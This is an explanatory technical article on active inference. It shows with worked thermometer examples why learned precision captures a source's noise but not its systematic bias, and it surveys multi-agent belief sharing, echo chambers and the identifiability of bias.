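# Why learned precision tracks a source's noise but not its systematic bias, and how a receiver can correct for bias

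## Precision, noise and bias in an agent that learns from reports

Active inference is a mathematical theory of how an agent perceives, learns and acts when it cannot observe the state of the world directly. The neuroscientist Karl Friston and his collaborators developed it, and some researchers now use it to design software agents that share what they know. Such an agent gives each source of information a weight, called its precision, which reflects how tightly the source's readings cluster. Tightly clustered readings can still be wrong. In a room at 20 °C, one thermometer might read 18, 21, 22 and 19, which average to the true temperature. Another that always reads three degrees high shows 23 every time, and taking more readings will not change its average.

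### The report equation

A short equation separates the two kinds of error. Let x be the truth and y the report:

y = x + b + ε

The term ε is noise, error that varies from report to report and averages to zero. Its standard deviation is σ and its variance is σ². The term b is bias, error that stays the same or follows a rule across reports. The sender is the instrument, person or program that produces y, and the receiver is the agent that decides what to believe from it. A badly calibrated gauge and a liar can have the same b, so bias doesn't imply any particular motive.

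Averaging reduces noise but not bias. The mean of n independent reports has an error of b plus a noise term whose standard deviation is σ/√n. The erratic thermometer has a σ of about 1.6 degrees, so the noise in an average of 100 of its readings has a standard deviation of about 0.16 degrees. The steady thermometer's bias remains three degrees however many readings are averaged.

Measurement science has long distinguished noise from systematic bias. The JCGM, the joint committee that maintains the international vocabulary of metrology, defines measurement bias as the estimate of a systematic error; here b stands for the error itself, whether or not anyone has estimated it. The same vocabulary, as quoted by the International Association of Geoanalysts, uses "trueness" for how closely the average of infinitely many repeated measurements agrees with a reference value. Repeated readings of an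 unchanging quantity are enough to compute their scatter, but judging trueness also requires a reference value.

Precision is the inverse of variance, 1/σ². A source with σ = 2 has a precision of 0.25, and one with σ = 0.1 has a precision of 100. The formula does not include the bias b. Active inference also uses the word for other quantities, and *How light reshapes the mind* distinguishes the precision of an agent's plans from the precision of the link between hidden states and observations. Only the second matters for weighing reports.

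### From a report to a belief

To interpret a report, the receiver needs a generative model, a probabilistic account of how hidden states produce its observations, including reports. In an example from *Active inference on discrete state-spaces* (Da Costa, Parr and colleagues, 2020), the sensation of warmth is the observation and the temperature of the heat source is the hidden state. The model consists of a prior and a likelihood. The prior is what the receiver believes about the hidden state before the report arrives, and the likelihood gives the probability of each possible report for each possible state. Bayes' rule combines them into a posterior, the receiver's belief after the report.

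Exact posteriors often take too much computation, so an active-inference agent looks for an approximate belief that minimises variational free energy. Da Costa and colleagues write this quantity as complexity minus accuracy. Complexity measures how far the new belief has moved from the prior, and accuracy measures how well it accounts for the observations. Minimising free energy therefore favours a belief that explains the report while staying close to the prior. The agent chooses its actions using a related quantity, expected free energy, which favours actions expected to yield information or outcomes the agent prefers.

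For one Gaussian (bell-curve) report the calculation is short. Suppose the prior has mean μ₀ and precision π₀, the report y has precision π, and the model predicts that y will equal x on average. The prediction error is y − μ₀, the gap between the report and what the model predicted. The new estimate is

μ = μ₀ + K(y − μ₀), where K = π / (π₀ + π)

and the precision of the new belief is π₀ + π. Bogacz (2017), in *A tutorial on the free-energy framework for modelling perception and learning*, derives the general form of this rule as a balance between two pulls. One draws the estimate towards the prior and the other towards the observation, each in proportion to its reliability, and the estimate comes to rest where they cancel.

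Suppose a receiver expects 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2, which is a prior precision of 0.25. A thermometer with σ = 1, or a precision of 1, reports 23. Then K = 1/1.25 = 0.8, so the estimate moves four fifths of the way to the reported value, to 22.4. The standard deviation of the belief falls from 2 to about 0.9. If the thermometer were much noisier, with σ = 4, K would be 0.2 and the estimate would be 20.6.

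The likelihood can allow for reports that differ from the truth on average. In Bogacz's example, a simple animal judges the size of a food item from the light it reflects, and the expected light intensity is the square of the size. The animal expects a size of 3 and observes an intensity of 2, with both variances equal to 1. Its best estimate of the size is about 1.6, which lies between the prior's 3 and the 1.4 that the light alone would suggest. If a sender distorts the truth in a known way, the receiver would include that distortion in the function that links the state to the expected observation.

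### How an agent learns precision

Nobody hands the receiver the value of σ. In Bogacz's account the agent learns it from its own prediction errors, with a small adjustment after each observation. Write e for the latest error and Σ for the current estimate of the variance. The adjustment is proportional to

½(e²/Σ² − 1/Σ)

which is positive when e² is larger than Σ and negative when it is smaller. Large surprises push the estimated variance up and small ones let it fall. It stops drifting, on average, when Σ equals the mean squared prediction error. If the receiver predicts 20 throughout, the erratic thermometer's readings give errors of −2, 1, 2 and −1, the mean of their squares is 2.5, and the precision settles near 0.4.

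These errors are measured from the model's prediction, not from the truth, so a consistent liar, a sender with low noise and large bias, can have high precision. Bogacz notes that a variance estimate close to zero makes the computation slow or unstable, so Friston's earlier model kept the estimate at 1 or above. The floor was there for numerical reasons, but it also limits the precision any single source can reach.

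Precision affects where an agent looks as well as how much it revises its beliefs. In *Uncertainty, epistemics and active inference*, Parr and Friston (2017) simulated an agent that inspects four stimuli and whose only goal is to reduce its uncertainty. It looked less often at a location it believed to be imprecise, since looking there would hardly change its beliefs. They compare this to the drunkard who searches for his key under the streetlamp, whose behavior is optimal on their account. An agent that chooses among senders by the same rule would tend to consult the ones it already rates as precise.

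### The likelihood matrix

Many active-inference models use categories such as "cold", "mild" and "hot" instead of continuous quantities. The likelihood is then a matrix, usually written **A**, with a column for each state and a row for each report. Each entry is the probability of that report given that state. If the sender never errs, **A** is the identity matrix, with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere. If the sender is noisy, the probability in each column is spread over several reports. In a mild room, for example, it might report cold, mild and hot with probabilities 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2.

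Parr and Friston add a precision parameter, ζ, to this matrix. In *Contextual perception under active inference*, the agent raises every entry in a column to the power ζ and rescales the column to sum to one. With ζ = 2, the column above becomes 0.09, 0.82 and 0.09. With ζ = 0, every report is equally likely whatever the state, so the reports carry no information about it. According to *Hallucinations both in and out of context*, the matrix approaches the identity matrix as ζ rises.

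That last statement holds only if each column already peaks on the diagonal, where report and state match, because the exponent ζ can sharpen or flatten a column but can't move its peak. A receiver with a diagonal matrix can lower ζ to account for a noisy sender, but no value of ζ can represent a sender that reports "hot" whenever the room is mild.

An agent can also learn the matrix entries themselves. In the scheme that Da Costa and colleagues describe, the agent keeps Dirichlet counts, a running tally of how often each report has accompanied each state, and divides each count by its column total to get a probability. A matrix learned this way could in principle put the peak in the right place. But the states are hidden, so the agent has to infer them to update the tally, and its inferences may rest on the same reports.

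### Agents that share beliefs

So far the sender could have been a thermometer. In multi-agent active inference, the sender is another agent with its own generative model, and it sends beliefs. In *Designing Ecosystems of Intelligence from First Principles*, Friston, Ramstead and colleagues (2024) base a research programme for artificial intelligence on this kind of exchange. They propose a network of human and artificial agents that pool evidence by passing messages, instead of a single large system. They illustrate this with an elephant in a dark room. One person feeling around will eventually touch a tail, some legs and a trunk, and work out what is there. Six people spread around the room who call out what they feel will work it out much sooner, provided they share a language and a notion of what a trunk is.

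Under the proposal, a message must hold the sufficient statistics of a belief, the numbers that fully specify a probability distribution, including a measure of uncertainty. A message about temperature would give a best estimate and its precision. Each message must also state which part of the shared model it concerns and where it came from. Receivers choose which messages to attend to by expected information gain, which is how much they expect a message to reduce their uncertainty. The January 2024 roadmap set an eight-year horizon for the final stage, a full-scale network of this kind, and described its theory as established but its prototypes as only "aspirational".

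The precision included in a message indicates how sure the sender is, but not whether that confidence is justified or whether the sender is right. The listed contents also have no field for systematic error. The declared origin helps here, because it lets the receiver at least keep a separate record for each sender.

In *Federated inference and belief sharing*, Friston, Parr and colleagues (2024) simulated three agents that keep watch back to back, each able to see about a third of the horizon, while an intruder that may be a predator circles them. Each agent broadcasts its beliefs about where the intruder is, how near it is and whether it is friendly, and the others hear these beliefs as observations. The last agent to see the intruder did so at the fifth time step, but it had already settled on the intruder's location by the third. With communication switched off, it did not settle on the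 location until the fifth. Confident agents dominate the exchange because a precise belief is, in effect, spoken more loudly than an uncertain one.

### Reading messages through an identity mapping

The receiver still needs a likelihood for the reports it hears. The sentinels use an identity matrix, so they take a report of "location 4" to mean location 4. In *Belief sharing*, Çatal, Van de Maele and colleagues (2024) examine what happens when agents exchange posteriors in this way, and call the choice naive. Their agents search for an object on a graph of connected locations. An agent at the object's location sees it with probability 0.8, and an agent elsewhere falsely sees it with probability 0.2.

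In one simulation, two agents began with a slight belief that the object was at location 11 or 13. The experimenters restricted their movement so that neither could gather evidence about where it was. Both agents still grew steadily more confident, because each received its own prior back from the other and treated it as new evidence. Çatal and colleagues call this an echo chamber. With two possible places and an identity mapping, the receiver multiplies its odds by the sender's odds. If both agents start at 60% for the left-hand place and neither observes anything, one exchange takes both to 69%, a second to 84%, a third to 96% and a fourth to 99.8%.

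In the companion failure, which the paper calls self-doubt, four agents all start out strongly convinced that the object is at location 1. They can move, and each eventually visits location 1 and fails to find the object there, yet the belief persists. With the sighting probabilities above, one failed look divides the odds on location 1 by four, but one message from a teammate who still holds odds of twenty to one would multiply them by twenty.

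Çatal and colleagues propose fixing this by having agents share only the likelihood part of their belief, which is what the latest observation implies, without the prior. Both failures disappear when they rerun the simulations this way. Across all combinations of starting points and object locations, however, agents that shared likelihoods found the object about as often as agents that shared posteriors, and both groups did better than agents that did not communicate. The echo chamber therefore seems to harm performance in this task only under particular starting conditions.

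Wu, Imani and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Fusion and Coordinated Exploration in Multi-Robot Active Inference*, quantify the double counting for teams of robots that learn a common map. If n robots multiply their posteriors together, they count their shared prior n times, and in the Gaussian case the precision grows at least n-fold at every synchronisation, whatever the data. Three robots that synchronise five times would inflate it at least 243-fold. To avoid this, each robot sends only the evidence it has gathered since the last exchange. The team then reaches the same belief as a single agent with all the data, under the assumptions of the proof, which include independent observations given the state of the world.

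Both remedies stop agents from counting a prior twice, but neither corrects for a sender whose evidence is skewed. A teammate whose camera places every object one location too far along will send a likelihood message that peaks in the wrong place, and the receiver will add it in. Wu and colleagues count it as an advantage that the receiver needs no knowledge of the sender's sensors, but without that knowledge it cannot correct for a faulty one. Çatal and colleagues assumed full and honest collaboration, and left dishonest agents and how to discount untrusted ones to future work.

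A receiver can avoid taking messages at face value. In *Epistemic Communities under Active Inference*, Albarracin, Demekas and colleagues (2022) presented an earlier model of social media that treated other agents' beliefs as hidden states an observer must infer from their posts. Their agents also had a built-in expectation that like-minded sources provide better information, and echo chambers formed in that model too. The agents' trust followed agreement, and neither agreement nor scatter measures whether a source is telling the truth.

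The identity mapping sets b = 0 in the report equation. The receiver therefore expects a sender who believes x to report x, and expects that belief to be accurate to within the sender's declared uncertainty. A distortion does no harm if both sides know about it. In the sentinel study, Friston and colleagues point out that any permutation matrix would work as well as the identity, as if the agents had agreed to swap the words for "left" and "right". Errors arise when the receiver's model omits a distortion in the sender's reports. In the worked example above, a report of 23 moved the receiver from 20 to 22.4. If the room is really at 20 and the thermometer reads three degrees high, the entire 2.4-degree shift is error. A receiver whose likelihood included b = 3 would have predicted a reading of 23, found no prediction error, and stayed at 20.

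## Why a consistently wrong sender can earn high precision

Whether learned precision ignores a sender's bias depends on what the receiver can compare the reports with and what it can learn under its model. If the receiver has only the reports, precision tracks noise and not bias. If it later finds out the truth but its model has no place for a bias, that claim is only half true, because the bias lowers the sender's precision but the receiver treats it as noise. If it finds out the truth and can learn any link between states and reports, the claim is false, and a consistent liar's reports become good evidence.

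In the example used throughout, two senders report the temperature, in degrees, of a room that the receiver cannot enter. Sender A has b = 3 and σ = 1, so when the room is at 20, about two thirds of its reports fall between 22 and 24. Sender B is unbiased, with b = 0 and σ = 2, so about two thirds of its reports fall between 18 and 22. The mean squared error of a single report is b² + σ², which is 10 for A and 4 for B. A receiver that could hear only one sender and had to take its report at face value should choose B.

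The derivation assumes that the receiver adjusts its noise estimates in response to its errors, which some designs don't do. *Closed-form predictive coding via hierarchical Gaussian filters* (2026) discusses predictive coding networks, which pass predictions down a hierarchy and prediction errors up it. Classical versions fix precision at a standard value. In a hierarchy where each level predicts only the values of the level below, the precision of beliefs settles at a point that depends on the network's structure, not on how accurate its predictions were. For prediction errors to change that precision, some part of the model must also predict variability. A receiver with equal, fixed precisions would average A and B, for an average error of 1.5 degrees.

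### With reports alone, the estimate absorbs the bias

Suppose each sender first reports many times on one unchanging temperature x. The average of A's reports approaches x + 3, which is 23 if the room is at 20. These reports would be equally probable if the room were at 20 and the bias b were 3, if the room were at 23 with no bias, or if the room were at 26 with a bias of −3. The receiver therefore cannot separate x from b, however many reports it gets. A receiver that interprets reports through an identity mapping assumes b = 0 and concludes that the room is at 23.

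It then measures A's noise from the residuals, the gaps between the reports and this estimate. Because the estimate already contains the bias, the subtraction removes it:

y − (x + b) = ε

A's squared residuals average 1, so its learned precision is 1. B's reports scatter around the true value with a mean squared residual of 4, so its learned precision is 0.25.

A changing temperature wouldn't reveal A's bias either. If the receiver tracks the changes through A's reports, its estimate stays three degrees too high, and the residuals look like those of an unbiased sender with the same noise. The bias would show up if the receiver firmly believed, on other grounds, that the room was at 20. But that belief would be a reference, meaning information about the true value that doesn't come from the sender's own reports.

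The same problem arises in perception. Hong, Badde and Landy (2021), in *Causal inference regulates audiovisual spatial recalibration via its influence on audiovisual perception*, point out that a single sensory cue can carry information about its own reliability but not its accuracy. When the brain weights cues by reliability, the more precise cue dominates the result, whether or not it is more accurate.

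This is what happens when A and B both report on a new temperature. With no other information, the receiver gives A a weight of 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2. The average error of the combined estimate is

0.8 × 3 + 0.2 × 0 = 2.4 degrees

The receiver calculates that its estimate has a variance of 1/1.25 = 0.8, or a standard deviation of about 0.9. The actual root-mean-square error is about 2.6, which is worse than the 2.0 the receiver would get by using B alone or the 1.9 it would get by weighting both senders equally.

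### Why disagreement counts against the honest sender

The two senders differ by three degrees on average. Over many pairs of readings, a steady gap like this shows that at least one sender is biased, though not which one. *A review of human sensory dynamics*, which covers models of how drivers steer and control speed, holds that nobody can divide the differences between sensory channels into noise and bias without knowing the biases beforehand, which is right for a single pair of readings. A receiver whose model contains only noise cannot infer bias even from many pairs, so it has to explain the gap by raising its variance estimates.

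*The generalized Hierarchical Gaussian Filter* (2023) gives an update for this purpose. The filter is a family of models that track changing quantities together with their variability, and an optional "noise parent" learns how noisy an input is. The learned variance stops changing when it equals

(y − μ)² + V

where μ is the receiver's estimate after it has taken in the reports and V is the variance of that estimate. The first term is the squared residual. The second allows for the possibility that the estimate itself is off. Bogacz's simpler rule, which works with a single best guess, has only the first term.

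To apply this to A and B, let d be the difference between their reports. Its mean is 3, and its mean square is 3² + 1² + 2² = 14. The combined estimate lies four fifths of the way from B's report to A's, so A's residual is 0.2d and B's is −0.8d. On average the new variances are

A: 0.2² × 14 + 0.8 = 1.36

B: 0.8² × 14 + 0.8 = 9.76

A's weight rises from 0.80 to 0.88, and the average error from 2.4 to 2.6 degrees. B's precision drops from 0.25 to about 0.10, although B reported honestly. The combined estimate lies close to A, so most of the gap between the senders becomes B's residual, and squaring the residuals increases the imbalance. If A had no bias, the mean square of d would be 5, the same formulas would return variances of 1 and 4, and the precisions would not change.

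Repeating the update brings the variances to about 1.4 and 12.6. A's weight settles near 0.90 and the average error near 2.7. Any two variances that add up to 14 would be equally stable, since the disagreement between two senders determines only their sum. The split depends on the starting variances. If the receiver had started with equal variances, it would have ended with 7 for each and weighted the senders equally. A's advantage therefore comes from the first stage, when the receiver measured each sender's scatter separately, and the later updates enlarge it.

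In one of the filter paper's simulations, an agent follows a hidden state through two cues, such as a sight and a sound, whose noise levels jump at different times. The agent detects the jumps, and when one cue becomes unreliable it relies more on the other. The simulation shows that the method handles changing noise well, but it doesn't test bias, because both cues were centred on the hidden state. The paper's list of symbols includes a bias parameter for inputs, but the update equations for continuous inputs leave it out and set the predicted reading equal to the predicted state.

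### With a reference but no bias term, bias counts as noise

Now suppose that the receiver finds out the true temperature after each report, and learns each sender's variance from the errors y − x. For A these errors are 3 + ε. Their mean square is b² + σ², so the learned precision tends to

1/(b² + σ²) = 1/(9 + 1) = 0.1

B's precision stays at 0.25. The order of the two senders has reversed, and the receiver now prefers the honest one.

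The receiver still treats A's bias as noise. It can adjust only the width of the error distribution, and the calculation squares each error, which discards its sign. If both have σ = 1, a sender with a constant bias of three degrees high gets the same precision as one that is biased three degrees high half the time and three degrees low the other half. An unbiased sender with a σ of about 3.2 would also get that precision.

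When the receiver has one report from each sender, this discounting gives new weights of 0.29 for A and 0.71 for B, which minimize the mean squared error.

| How the receiver weighs one report from each sender | Weight on A | Average error | Root-mean-square error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Precisions learned from scatter | 0.80 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| The same, after one further update | 0.88 | 2.6 | 2.8 |
| Equal weights | 0.50 | 1.5 | 1.9 |
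| B alone | 0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Precisions learned against the truth | 0.29 | 0.9 | 1.7 |

The receiver becomes overconfident when A reports repeatedly on the same thing. Suppose the receiver has learned a precision of 0.1 for A from past cases, which is a variance of 10, and A now sends 100 reports on one fixed temperature that the receiver doesn't know. The receiver averages the reports, divides the variance by 100, and concludes that its error has a standard deviation of √0.1, or about 0.32 degrees. The actual error is about 3 degrees, because averaging doesn't remove the bias. The true temperature is more than nine standard deviations from the receiver's estimate, so the receiver would dismiss it as practically impossible.

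The model mistakenly treats the three-degree bias as a new random error in each report, so the errors should cancel out over a hundred reports. They don't, because the bias is the same every time. For a single report, the receiver's expected and actual errors are both about 3.2 degrees. From the second report onwards, the actual error is larger than the expected error.

Adding B only partly corrects the error. With 100 reports from each sender and the weights above, the estimate is off by about 0.86 degrees, while the receiver believes that its standard deviation is 0.17. B's 100 reports alone would have given a standard error of 0.2, which would have accurately reflected the estimate's uncertainty. Discounting A more heavily only delays the problem. Suppose a receiver starts at the correct 20 degrees with a standard deviation of 2 and gives each of A's reports a precision of 0.01. After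 100 reports its estimate has moved to 22.4, the same as after one report at precision 1. As long as A's weight is above zero, enough reports will bring the estimate to 23. Removing the error requires a bias term in the model.

Feedback can also make an accurate source less accurate when the receiver doesn't track each source's bias separately, as experiments on the sense of self-motion show. *Walking humans and running mice*, a review of how humans and animals perceive motion, describes studies in which vision and the balance organs signalled directions 10° apart. Rewards gave the subjects feedback about accuracy. When the less reliable cue was inaccurate, they recalibrated only that cue. When the more reliable cue was inaccurate, they shifted both together. This made the reliable cue more accurate, but it made the noisier cue, which had been right, less accurate. *Contrary neuronal recalibration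 in different multisensory cortical areas* attributes such joint shifts to comparing the feedback with the combined estimate instead of with each cue.

The joint shift can look like a success because it removes the error in the combined estimate. Before any correction, a receiver that gives A a weight of 0.8 and B a weight of 0.2 finds its combined estimate 2.4 degrees too high. If it subtracts 2.4 from both senders' reports, A is still 0.6 too high and B is now 2.4 too low, but the weighted average of these errors is zero. Feedback on the combined estimate therefore no longer shows an error, even though the receiver has the wrong correction for both senders. Whenever B reports alone, the receiver's estimate will be 2.4 degrees too low.

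### When the reference is the receiver's own view

*Trust as Predictive Precision*, a paper from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, defines trust in much the same way. Its agents exchange noisy messages about their internal representations of the world. Each agent learns a precision for every other agent by minimising expected log loss, a penalty that is larger when the agent gave the actual message a lower probability. Trust is the precision the agent arrives at after accounting for irreducible noise in the source and mismatch between the two agents' representations.

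For Gaussian errors the calculation is short. The expected log loss of a message, apart from a constant, is

½(ln Σ + E[e²]/Σ)

which is smallest when Σ equals the mean squared error E[e²]. If a steady mismatch m separates the two agents' representations, the best precision is 1/(m² + σ²). This is the formula for a sender with a known reference and no bias term, with m in place of b. Mismatch lowers trust in the same way as noise does, and the receiver doesn't translate it away.

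Unlike b, m measures the distance between two agents, either of which could be wrong. If the receiver's own thermometer reads three degrees high, A has no mismatch relative to the receiver's representation and gets a precision of 1, while unbiased B gets 1/(9 + 4), or about 0.08. The paper derives homophily-like influence, in which similar agents sway one another more, from the same residual model. It adds that agreement supports trust only through calibrated predictive reliability, a condition that screens out a source that agrees by chance but not one that reliably shares the receiver's error.

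### With checked answers and a free likelihood matrix, the liar is useful

In a simpler version of the example, the room is either cold or hot, equally often, and each sender reports which. Sender A now states the opposite of the truth in 90% of its reports. Sender B tries to be accurate and is right in 70%. After every report, the receiver learns the true state and adds one to the matching cell of a tally, which serves as its likelihood matrix.

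Suppose that the tally starts with a count of one in every cell, and that 100 checked reports arrive from A, 50 for each state. When the room was hot, A said "cold" about 45 times and "hot" about 5 times. The learned probability that A says "cold" in a hot room is 46/52, or 0.88. When A next says "cold", Bayes' rule gives a probability of 0.88 that the room is hot. The receiver has worked out that A lies and has inverted its reports. The same procedure gives B's reports a reliability of 36/52, or 0.69, so the liar has become the better source. In terms of the true rates, one of A's reports carries 0.37 nats of information about the room and one of B's carries 0.08. (A nat is the unit of information that goes with natural logarithms, and a fair coin toss holds 0.69 of them.)

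An initial belief in A's honesty slows this down only a little. If the receiver starts as though it had already seen eight true reports and two false ones for each state, about eight checked reports per state are enough to make it lean towards inverting A's reports.

The result depends on the matrix being free to take any shape. A receiver that can adjust only the exponent ζ cannot invert A's reports. Suppose that its fixed matrix gives a true report a probability of 0.9. With the exponent, this becomes

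0.9^ζ / (0.9^ζ + 0.1^ζ)

For A, the expression should equal 0.1, which would require ζ = −1. But precision cannot be negative, and the expression is at least 0.5 for every ζ ≥ 0. The best the receiver can do is set ζ to zero, treat A's reports as coin tosses, and lose the 0.37 nats of information in each one.

A free matrix can't recover information that the sender's rule has destroyed. If the categories are cold, mild and hot, a sender that reports one step too high will report "mild" for cold and "hot" for both mild and hot. Even a receiver that has learned this rule perfectly can't tell a mild room from a hot one when it gets the report "hot". If the sender always reports "hot", its reports carry no information about the room.

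The checks matter as much as the free matrix, because without them the receiver has to guess the state from the report before it can add to the tally. If it starts out thinking that A is truthful 60% of the time, every "hot" adds 0.6 to the cell for a hot room and 0.4 to the cell for a cold one, and every "cold" does the reverse. After a thousand reports, half of them "hot", the receiver's estimate is still 60%, whether A is lying or honest.

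Friston and colleagues use tallies of this type in the second part of their study of belief sharing, where a simulated child learns its elders' language by accumulating Dirichlet counts. In this framework, learning a language is the same problem as learning to interpret a consistent liar. The receiver can learn a word's unexpected meaning if that meaning stays the same and the receiver has another source of information about what the word describes.

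### Choosing messages by information gain favours the low-noise sender

So far the receiver has heard both senders. When it must choose whom to hear, it goes by expected information gain. For a Gaussian belief with variance v and a sender with precision π, this is

½ ln(1 + vπ)

With a prior variance of 4 and the precisions the receiver learned from scatter, A offers ½ ln 5 = 0.80 nats and B offers ½ ln 2 = 0.35 nats, so the receiver picks A. If its prior is centred correctly on average, A's message raises its mean squared error from 4 to 6.56, though the receiver believes the error has fallen to 0.8. A message from B would have reduced the error to 2.

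The gain always rises with π, so A still offers more than B at every later choice, even as the receiver becomes more certain. A receiver that can hear only one sender at a time, and cares only about learning the temperature, would therefore never choose B. It would never notice the steady three-degree gap between the two senders, which is the only sign available to it that something is wrong.

In the ecosystem proposal, Friston and colleagues describe message selection by this rule as "in principle" a solved problem, at least in the simple case. A footnote sets aside more complex cases, in which agents prefer certain kinds of partner and echo chambers form. The receiver here has no such preference and selects messages only for information, but it still chooses the worse sender because it calculates the information gain from a likelihood that omits A's bias.

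Selection by information gain is only as good as the model that supplies the likelihood. If the receiver has checked past reports and learned a precision of 0.1 for A, the expected gain from A falls to 0.17 nats, and the same rule selects B. If it has learned A's bias and can subtract it, A does offer 0.80 nats and is the right choice. In the two-answer example, too, the rule would correctly favour the liar over the honest sender. The claim that the problem is solved therefore depends on the receiver already understanding its senders.

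### A predictable partner need not be a trusted one

In simulations reported in *Partner-Specific Affective Precision in Social Active Inference* (Shah and Pashea, 2026), precision followed predictability in a social setting. An active-inference agent played an investment game with four scripted partners. In each round, the agent had 10 units and could invest up to 5 with one partner. It got back one and a half times its investment if the partner cooperated and lost the investment if the partner defected.

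The agent keeps a separate measure of confidence for each partner. Before it updates its beliefs about a partner, it looks up the probability p it had assigned to what the partner just did. Confidence changes in proportion to ln(p/0.5), so it rises when the agent predicted better than a coin toss and falls when it did worse. The formula does not include the payoff. An "exploiter" in a hostile mood cooperates 10% of the time, and a "cooperator" in a trusting mood cooperates 95% of the time. If the agent knows the partner's type and mood, ln(p/0.5) averages 0.37 for the hostile exploiter and 0.49 for the trusting cooperator. The average is zero for a partner who cooperates at random half the time.

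Over 30 runs of 200 rounds, the agent's precision for a partner had a correlation of −0.66 with how surprising that partner's responses were, and of 0.09 (with a 95% interval that includes zero) with how much the partner paid. Both are partial correlations that control for the number of encounters and the other signal. Shah and Pashea acknowledge that the first result is partly built in, since surprise drives the update. They wanted to see whether the link would survive once the agent could choose its partners and investments. It did, though it weakened to −0.45 when the agent pooled its confidence across all four partners.

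The precision here is policy precision, which controls how firmly the agent commits to its preferred plan. It doesn't set the weight of anyone's testimony, and the partners in the game make no statements, so the result doesn't show that active-inference agents trust reliable cheats. The agent infers each partner's type and mood separately. Investing has a positive expected return only if the partner is more than two-thirds likely to cooperate, and each unit invested with the hostile exploiter loses 0.85 on average. An agent that is confident in its model of the exploiter can therefore commit firmly to giving it nothing. Similarly, a receiver could be very sure that a sender will lie and believe none of its messages.

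When the simulation let the agent update its confidence but not act on it, the agent's choices among plans were more spread out, by 0.77 nats, while its confidence varied to a similar degree. This supports the view that the mechanism affects commitment but does not change the rule for updating beliefs about partners. In another test, an exploiter switched from trusting to hostile at round 31. The agent carried over its confidence from the earlier rounds and could not infer that this confidence was out of date. It still earned about 58 units more over 120 rounds than an agent without the mechanism.

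The word "trust" thus covers at least two quantities in this literature. *Trust as Extended Control* (2021), an account of how people come to trust robots, proposed comparing different kinds of precision with established measures of trust to find out which kind matches the everyday idea. Dealing with a hostile exploiter would distinguish the kinds of precision, because an agent can be highly confident in its plan for handling such a partner but have no confidence in what the partner says. Sender A exploits a receiver that uses a single number for both kinds of confidence and computes it from scatter.

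## Finding out what could reveal the bias

To correct a sender's bias, a receiver needs data that depend on that bias. A quantity is identifiable if enough data of the available kind would determine it. Whoever builds the receiver can often check whether a quantity is identifiable before any reports arrive, by looking for two accounts of the world that predict exactly the same data. If such a pair exists, no amount of that data will show which one is right.

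### Truth and bias enter the report as a sum

With one sender, such a pair always exists, as with the room that could equally well be at 20, 23 or 26 degrees. For any number c, (x, b) and (x + c, b − c) predict the same reports:

(x + c) + (b − c) + ε = x + b + ε

Only the receiver's prior beliefs can divide the sum into truth and bias.

Suppose the receiver has heard sender A, the low-noise sender that reads three degrees high, often enough to know that the temperature and the bias add up to 23. The receiver's prior for the temperature is centred on 20 with a standard deviation of 2, and its prior for the bias is centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 1. It divides the surplus of three degrees in proportion to the prior variances, four to one, and estimates a temperature of 22.4 and a bias of 0.6. If its prior for the bias had a standard deviation of 2, it would divide the surplus equally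 and estimate 21.5 and 1.5. More reports from A would not change these estimates, or reduce the standard deviation of the receiver's belief about the temperature, which is 0.9 in the first case and 1.4 in the second. This uncertainty stops shrinking as data accumulate, which is a sign that the temperature isn't identifiable from A's reports.

### Swapped labels

When reports are categories, swapping the names of the states produces the matching pair. Suppose a room is hot on 30% of days, and a sender says "hot" on 80% of hot days and 10% of cold days. Now suppose the room is hot on 70% of days, and the sender says "hot" on 10% of hot days and 80% of cold days. Either way, 31% of the reports are "hot", and if days are independent, every sequence of reports is equally probable under both accounts. The second account only swaps the two states' prior probabilities and their columns in the likelihood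 matrix, but the sender is mostly honest in the first account and mostly lying in the second. If hot and cold days are equally common, the swap doesn't change the prior over states, which is why the receiver in the earlier two-state example stayed at 60% however many unchecked reports it tallied.

Hearing more senders doesn't remove the symmetry. In *Surrogate Scoring Rules and a Uniform Dominant Truth Serum*, Liu and Chen (2018) study how to score people's answers when nobody knows the right ones. They point out that every world in which people report truthfully has a mirror world in which everyone reports the opposite of what they saw, and both worlds produce the same pattern of answers. Telling them apart takes at least one bit of outside information, the answer to one yes-or-no question.

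One bit can also be enough. Liu and Chen assume many senders whose errors are independent once the state is fixed, and a receiver that knows which state is more common. Let h be the share of hot days, and let u and v be the probabilities that a sender says "hot" on a hot day and on a cold day. The receiver counts how often one sender says "hot", how often two say it about the same day, and how often three do:

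hu + (1 − h)v = 0.31

hu² + (1 − h)v² = 0.199

hu³ + (1 − h)v³ = 0.1543

For the mostly honest senders above, only two solutions fit these values: h = 0.3 with u = 0.8 and v = 0.1, and its mirror image, h = 0.7 with u = 0.1 and v = 0.8. If the receiver knows that cold days are more common, it can discard the mirror image and learn the senders' error rates without seeing any true temperatures. Liu and Chen prove that agreement among four or more senders adds no further information. They exclude the case where both states are equally common, because the receiver then can't choose between the solutions by knowing which state is more common.

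### Why unlimited reports can leave two receivers apart

A receiver in the mirror example has no idea which way to read the reports. Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz (2016), in *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning*, show that a receiver that is almost sure how to read them can expect to learn the state, but that two such receivers may never agree.

In their main example, adapted here to the room, two receivers hear the same endless series of reports, and the room is either hot or cold throughout. The first receiver is 99% sure that a hot room produces the report "hot" 70% of the time, to within half a percentage point, and that a cold room produces "cold" equally often. The second believes the same, but with 72% instead of 70%. Each assigns the remaining 1% to the possibility that the frequencies could be anything. The first receiver starts with a probability of 1/3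 that the room is hot, and the second starts with 2/3.

Suppose 70% of the reports are "hot". The first receiver considers this frequency about 9,900 times as likely in a hot room as in a cold one, so it becomes practically certain that the room is hot. The second expected the frequency to fall in one of two narrow ranges, and 70% is in neither, so it concludes that the reports carry no information and leaves its probability that the room is hot at 2/3. At other frequencies, the two receivers' probabilities differ by at least as much. Both will forecast the next report correctly because they agree on how often the sender says "hot", even though they disagree on what the word implies about the room.

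The final beliefs will still differ by at least a third even if each receiver's 1% doubt shrinks towards zero and the 70% and 72% move closer together. Each receiver is nearly certain beforehand that it will learn the truth and that the other will not. Acemoglu and colleagues prove that every model with known signal frequencies has a model of this kind close to it.

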